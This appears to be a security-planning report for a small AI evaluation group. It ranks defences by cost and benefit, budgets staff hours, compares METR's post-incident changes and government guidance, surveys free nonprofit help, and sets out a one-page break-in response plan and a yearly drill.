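| Private network; public files kept apart | 6 | 30% | 80% | 40 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Break-in plan and yearly drill | 9 | 40% | 10% | 12 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Lockdown Mode and ad blocking | 9 | 5% | 50% | 12 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Model proxies with spending limits | 4 | 30% | 70% | 40 | 5 | 0.8 |
| Alerts that lock accounts automatically | 9 | 40% | 20% | 24 | 8 | 0.6 |
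| Isolated test machines | 9 | 10% | 80% | 40 | 12 | 0.4 |

The top and bottom of the ranking are more reliable than the middle. Scores of 2.5, 2.4 and 2.3 are too close to rank those defences against each other. If phishing were half as likely as guessed, hardware keys would score 4.3, and the same four defences would come first.

The scores also overlap, so they can't simply be added up. Moving the finding and removing names from the notes lowers the priority of a staff login to 6, which cuts the score for hardware keys from 8.7 to 5.8. The table counts only the engineer's hours. If each of the twelve staff makes one five-minute check a week, the second-channel rule takes Fernhill another four hours a month that nobody will record.

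### Eighty hours a month

Once all thirteen defences are running, they take 43 hours a month to maintain. The engineer might spend another 12 on developers' contracts and security questions, and 10 on colleagues' lost laptops and locked accounts. That leaves 15 for whatever goes wrong. Those hours are best left unscheduled, since a single suspected break-in would use them up in two days.

Setting everything up takes 243 hours. If she gives up the free 15 hours during that period, she has 58 hours a month to split between set-up and upkeep. She works down the ranking and finishes the first four defences in 35 hours, in the first month. Progress then slows because each finished defence adds to the upkeep. By the sixth month she has only 27 hours left for new work, and she finishes the isolated test machines that month.

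She should make one exception to the ranking. Fernhill needs a one-page break-in plan from the first week, and writing it takes an hour or two. The full version and the drill can come later.

The order also means that Fernhill should not run AI agents on its own machines for the first five months. Until the isolated machines are ready, it can do question-and-answer tests and leave tests with tools to the developers. Once running, the isolated machines take 12 of the 43 hours of monthly upkeep, more than any other item. If the engineer went part-time and had only 40 hours a month for security, Fernhill would do better to stop hosting tests with tools, which would cut upkeep to 31 hours, than to do all thirteen jobs badly.

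### Set once, monthly care, specialist work

Some of these defences need attention only at setup and when something changes. Examples are switching off app passwords, moving the pathogen finding, putting public files in their own cloud account and setting a spending limit on a developer's key. They suit a small group, but somebody can undo them without anyone noticing, so the engineer should check them all once a year.

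Most of the other defences weaken without monthly upkeep. Software goes out of date, a new outside app needs approval, a researcher leaves, or an alert goes off so often that people stop reading it. The engineer can shift some of this work to colleagues. METR has software that automatically asks staff to confirm new logins to their accounts, since they know whether the logins were theirs. METR also enrols its administrators' separate accounts in Google's Advanced Protection, which Fernhill could do in an hour.

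A group needs a full-time security specialist if it wants to monitor its systems at all hours, hunt for intruders who have set off no alarm, put its own software on the public internet, or run agents with reduced safeguards for days at a time. METR asks for at least seven years' experience from the engineer who will secure its evaluation platform, which runs unreleased models' code on tasks lasting several days.

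Fernhill has already accepted that it cannot stop some attacks, such as a patient operation by a leading intelligence agency or an undetected phone exploit.

### What METR added after its incidents

METR's spending after its two incidents gives some idea of the cost. By 30 July 2026, it planned to hire a full-time security engineer in addition to its new security lead, and had engaged Calif to run more simulated attacks on its systems. By September it was advertising for a chief information security officer to run security as a separate team. The lowest salaries advertised for that post and for the platform security engineer total about $730,000 a year, before benefits.

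This is probably near the top of what a small evaluator would spend, because METR pays Berkeley salaries and runs far riskier tests than Fernhill does. But METR was already using most of the controls Fernhill is only now setting up, and had received an outside audit report several months earlier. It still concluded that security needed its own team, so Fernhill should not expect its first 243 hours to be enough.

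Several of METR's other changes take little work. It shut down old systems it no longer needed, which reduces both work and risk. It now reviews its threat model regularly. METR also expects its new security chief to advise on partnerships and model access before the organisation commits to them. At Fernhill, that means the engineer reads a developer's contract before the director signs it and estimates how many hours a month it will add. If the total exceeds 80 hours, the director has to turn something down or pay for more help.

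Paying for outside help makes most sense for jobs that come up once a year and need skills the engineer lacks. A week of simulated attacks by a good firm might cost $15,000 to $30,000, again a rough estimate. Fernhill should wait until the first six months of work are finished, or it will pay the firm to find gaps it already knows about.

### The 2024 guidance for civil society

Governments have written advice for groups with a similar problem. In May 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI, the US Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office and agencies in Canada, Estonia, Finland, Japan and the UK published *Mitigating Cyber Threats with Limited Resources*. The guide treats charities, think tanks, journalists and activists as "high-risk communities", because states often target them and they tend to have weak defences. It cites Microsoft's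 finding that NGOs and think tanks were the second most targeted sector for state-backed attacks in 2023, after information technology.

The agencies give organisations ten steps. Fernhill's list already covers most of them:

- prompt updates
- login methods that resist phishing
- closing unused accounts
- closing leavers' accounts
- giving each account as few rights as possible
- basic training
- a plan for break-ins, with practice

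The three steps missing from Fernhill's list all concern suppliers. The agencies advise organisations to choose suppliers carefully, review the contracts, and check the connections between their own systems and the suppliers'. Contracts should require suppliers to report security incidents to a contact whose details are up to date.

The breach at Comet shows why this belongs on an evaluator's list. According to Brinsa, an inactive account with no administrator rights or access to customers' workspaces was enough to obtain 29 keys. Fernhill's engineer could spend a morning listing every company whose staff or software can read Fernhill's material, such as its email host, its cloud provider and any tool that displays transcripts. She could then drop the ones nobody needs and give the rest an address for incident reports, which two people check.

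The agencies wrote the guide mainly to counter phishing and stolen passwords, so it does not cover how an evaluator should protect keys to unreleased models or contain a model under test. They also do not estimate how long each step takes, which a group with limited resources most needs to know.

No newer guide seems to have replaced the 2024 guide. In November 2025 CISA warned that attackers were using spyware and fake device-linking codes against users of messaging apps, including civil society groups. The warning still referred readers to the 2024 guide, along with the agency's updated advice on phones (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2025). However, a 2026 notice by the FBI and CISA gives a different phone number for reporting incidents than the guide does, and Fernhill should record the newer one.

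### How much US government help is left

The advice still holds, but the agency that published it has shrunk. McKay (2026) reports in *Who’s Going to Protect America’s Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* that CISA has lost about a third of its staff since President Trump returned to office. The administration asked Congress to cut $495 million from the agency's budget, and Congress cut around $300 million.

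More cuts to CISA may follow. McKay says the proposed 2027 budget is $386 million below the 2025 level. *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections* (Clark and Mannix, 2026) puts the cut at $700 million, which could mean 900 more layoffs. The two figures may start from different baselines. Neither is final, because Congress has not passed the budget and the government is running on temporary funding until 11 December. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, has said hundreds of new staff will join.

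CISA is also concentrating on power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure, and even their operators are getting less help. It has ended six kinds of free security assessment that its regional staff carried out for them, a decision that *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators* (Geller, 2026) links to workload. In October the agency began a year-long review of its services, according to *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026). An AI evaluator is not critical infrastructure in the usual sense, so CISA is unlikely to give it priority.

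James Lewis, a researcher at the Center for European Policy Analysis, told McKay that many of the local water utilities that relied on CISA have about a dozen employees, and "one guy does cybersecurity in his spare time". Fernhill is the same size and has slightly more time for security. It should assume that the US government will take its report of a break-in and may offer advice, but will not send anyone.

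### Free help, and whether AI safety groups qualify

Several other organisations help nonprofits for free. Most describe the groups they serve in terms that leave it unclear whether an AI evaluator would qualify.

| Help | What it offers | Whom it serves | Fernhill's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access Now's helpline | Emergency advice, day and night | Civil society | Unclear |
| Amnesty International's Security Lab | Help after a suspected targeted attack | Human rights defenders and civil society | Unclear, perhaps unlikely |
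| Protect.ngo | Incident response; volunteers who check websites and write policies | Frontline nonprofits | Possible if it is a nonprofit |
| Google's Advanced Protection | Stricter account security | Any holder of a Google account | Qualifies |
| CISA's list of tools for high-risk groups | Free and cheaper products from many suppliers | Civil society at higher risk | Each supplier decides |
| Reporting lines of the FBI, CISA and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre | Somewhere to report an attack | Victims in each country | Qualifies |

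It is unclear whether small AI safety organisations count as civil society. CISA and its partners include nonprofits, academic bodies and think tanks in the term, but describe them as "involved in defending human rights and advancing democracy". An AI evaluator could argue that telling the public about the dangers of powerful technology serves democracy. A helpline that also supports exiled journalists might reasonably help them first. A company such as Irregular would have a much weaker case than a charity.

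Protect.ngo, formerly the CyberPeace Institute, looks like the most promising of the unclear cases because it takes many kinds of nonprofits. The Internet Society Foundation's *When Cyberattacks Target the Helpers* gives examples including food banks, women's shelters, healthcare organisations and human rights groups. The foundation has supported Protect.ngo's running costs with a grant since late 2025, so Protect.ngo's funding does not depend on CISA's budget.

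CISA has kept a page of free and discounted tools, including practice scenarios for responding to an attack. It now labels its 2024 announcement of the page as archived. Some of the offers may have ended, so the engineer should confirm each one with the supplier before relying on it. If Fernhill is a registered charity, it can also ask its email and software suppliers for nonprofit rates.

She can settle most of the doubt in an hour by writing to Access Now and Protect.ngo to ask whether they would help a twelve-person group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities if it received a spyware warning or found an intruder. If both refuse, Fernhill needs a contract with a commercial firm.

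Philanthropic grants are a likelier source of money for that contract than any government. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face attack with METR, runs on a $36 million grant from the funder Coefficient Giving. Stan adds that the next wave of such funding depends on AI companies' stock market listings, which is in tension with evaluators' independence. Fernhill can at least ask its funders to pay for security separately, so that security does not compete with research for the same money.

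Several evaluators could also share a security specialist. Four groups splitting METR's lowest advertised salary of $328,000 would pay $82,000 each. But the specialist would become an attractive target for attackers and might see secrets belonging to rival developers. A shared specialist should therefore review settings and advise during break-ins, but should not have an account that opens any group's restricted store.

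### A plan for the day of a break-in

The plan should fit on one sheet of paper, and everyone should keep a copy at home. It needs to be on paper because an intruder may be reading the shared documents. It covers break-ins to accounts, laptops and servers. The separate steps for phones and runaway tests can go on the back.

**In the first hour**

1. Whoever suspects a break-in phones the engineer. If she does not answer within 15 minutes, they phone the second engineer, then the director. Nobody discusses it over work email or chat.
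2. The engineer locks the affected accounts, ends their open sessions and disconnects the affected machines from the network. If she does not know how the intruder got in, she takes every public service offline and closes the restricted store to everyone.
3. She preserves the evidence before cleaning anything. She copies the disks of affected machines, exports the logs before they expire, and writes down what she did and when.

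**On the same day**

4. Working from a clean computer, she replaces every password and key that the affected account or machine could reach. She also looks for anything the intruder added, such as an outside app, a linked device or a new login credential on a server.
5. The director calls the lawyer, then the helpline or commercial firm that has agreed to help, then the insurer if Fernhill has one. Automatic deletion stops.
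6. The director tells each developer whose material or keys the intruder might have reached, within 24 hours at the latest. If the intruder may hold a login to the developer's own systems, she phones straight away.

**In the following days**

7. Fernhill reports the break-in to the authorities. In the US, that means the local FBI office and CISA, on 1-844-729-2472. In the UK, the National Cyber Security Centre takes urgent calls on 03000 200 973.
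8. It warns anyone to whom the intruder could now write convincingly, including other evaluators and employees of the developers.
9. The engineer turns services back on one at a time, after a second person has agreed that the cause is known and fixed.

METR took most of these steps after its own incidents. The last step comes from its mistake in May, when it put a faulty public route back online before finding the bug.

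Professional investigators sometimes leave an intruder connected to learn more about them. Fernhill should not try this, because it has nobody to watch the intruder overnight, and the intruder could copy the finding while the engineer was taking notes.

The message to developers will be the hardest to send, because Fernhill's access depends on their trust and the facts will be incomplete. It should still go out on time and cover what Fernhill knows, what it does not yet know, which of that developer's models, keys or records the intruder may have reached, and when the next update will come. A developer that hears within a day can revoke a key or close a remote session itself. Some contracts set a shorter deadline, so the sheet should show the shortest one that applies.

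The plan must also work without the engineer. She may be on holiday or under suspicion, or the intruder may be using her account. The second engineer needs administrator rights on a separate account and a few hours of practice each year. The director needs the outside firm's phone number and the authority to spend money without waiting for the board.

### The yearly drill

A drill takes a morning. The policy specialist, who does not run the systems, can write a scenario and keep it secret. For example, a stranger writes to say that transcripts from one of Fernhill's unreleased models are on a public forum, and attaches a genuine-looking sample. The staff follow the sheet of paper, and the policy specialist plays the stranger, the developer and an impatient journalist.

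As part of the drill, the engineer, or preferably her deputy, should actually revoke and replace every API key, lock and unlock one account, and restore one file from a backup. Doing these jobs tends to reveal problems that talking through them does not, such as a key that nobody can find or a backup that has stopped working.

Fernhill should record four times:

- how long it took to reach somebody who could act
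- how long until that person locked the account
- how long until the last key was replaced
- how long until a usable message to the developer was ready

If the last key takes six hours, next year's aim might be two. The drill takes about 36 hours of staff time if all twelve people spend three hours on it, plus the engineer's preparation. She should list what went wrong, put a name and a date beside each repair, and choose the three that matter most, because the staff won't finish twenty before the next drill.

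### Whether a small group can keep out a determined state

A group of twelve cannot stop a government that is set on getting in, and a sceptical board member might therefore call these defences pointless. Even large companies with security departments struggle against leading intelligence agencies, and Fernhill's threat model lists an attack by one as an accepted risk.

Protecting its logins makes sense for Fernhill even if it can't stop a determined state operation, because most of the attacks it will face will come from ordinary attackers. The engineer guesses that an ordinary attacker would have a 40% chance of getting into a login within a year if Fernhill did nothing, while a determined state operation might have a 1% chance. Cheap measures would remove most of the 40% risk. They would also help against states, which try the easier methods first, and a contractor paid only on success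 has other targets.

The objection has force for a few items. A 1% chance each year adds up to about 10% over ten years (1 − 0.99^10). That may be tolerable for a draft report, but it would not be for a copy of an advanced model's weights or a working method for making a pathogen. Fernhill cannot defend such material well enough, so it should refuse to hold it and delete or move what it already has.

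### Whether security rules will drive small evaluators out

People who value small evaluators raise a second objection. Developers and governments may respond to the incidents of 2026 with security requirements so strict that only large organisations could meet them. Independent testing would then be left to a few firms that depend on developers for their income.

Fixed costs fall harder on small groups. A specialist paid $328,000 costs about $27,000 for each of Fernhill's twelve staff, but $3,280 each at an organisation of a hundred. Audits raise the same problem. METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* covers nine groups of requirements, including risk assessment, change management and physical access. Much of this means writing down procedures and keeping proof that people follow them, which would take Fernhill's engineer away from the work in her table.

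But the objection is much stronger against uniform rules than against rules that depend on what an evaluator holds. An evaluator that only queries a model and stores no hidden reasoning does not need the same controls as one that trains unreleased models further. If the sensitive material stays on the developer's machines, the developer's existing security department can meet most of the requirements. A small group could then qualify with only the controls in the first few rows of the table, which would take 35 hours and a box of hardware keys.

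A serious leak through one small evaluator could also drive others out, because it would give every developer a reason to restrict access for all of them, including the careful ones. Evaluators therefore have an interest in proposing a modest common standard before a developer's lawyers or a regulator writes one. Four or five groups could agree on it within a few months if they started from a list like Fernhill's, and could check one another's settings once a year at almost no cost.
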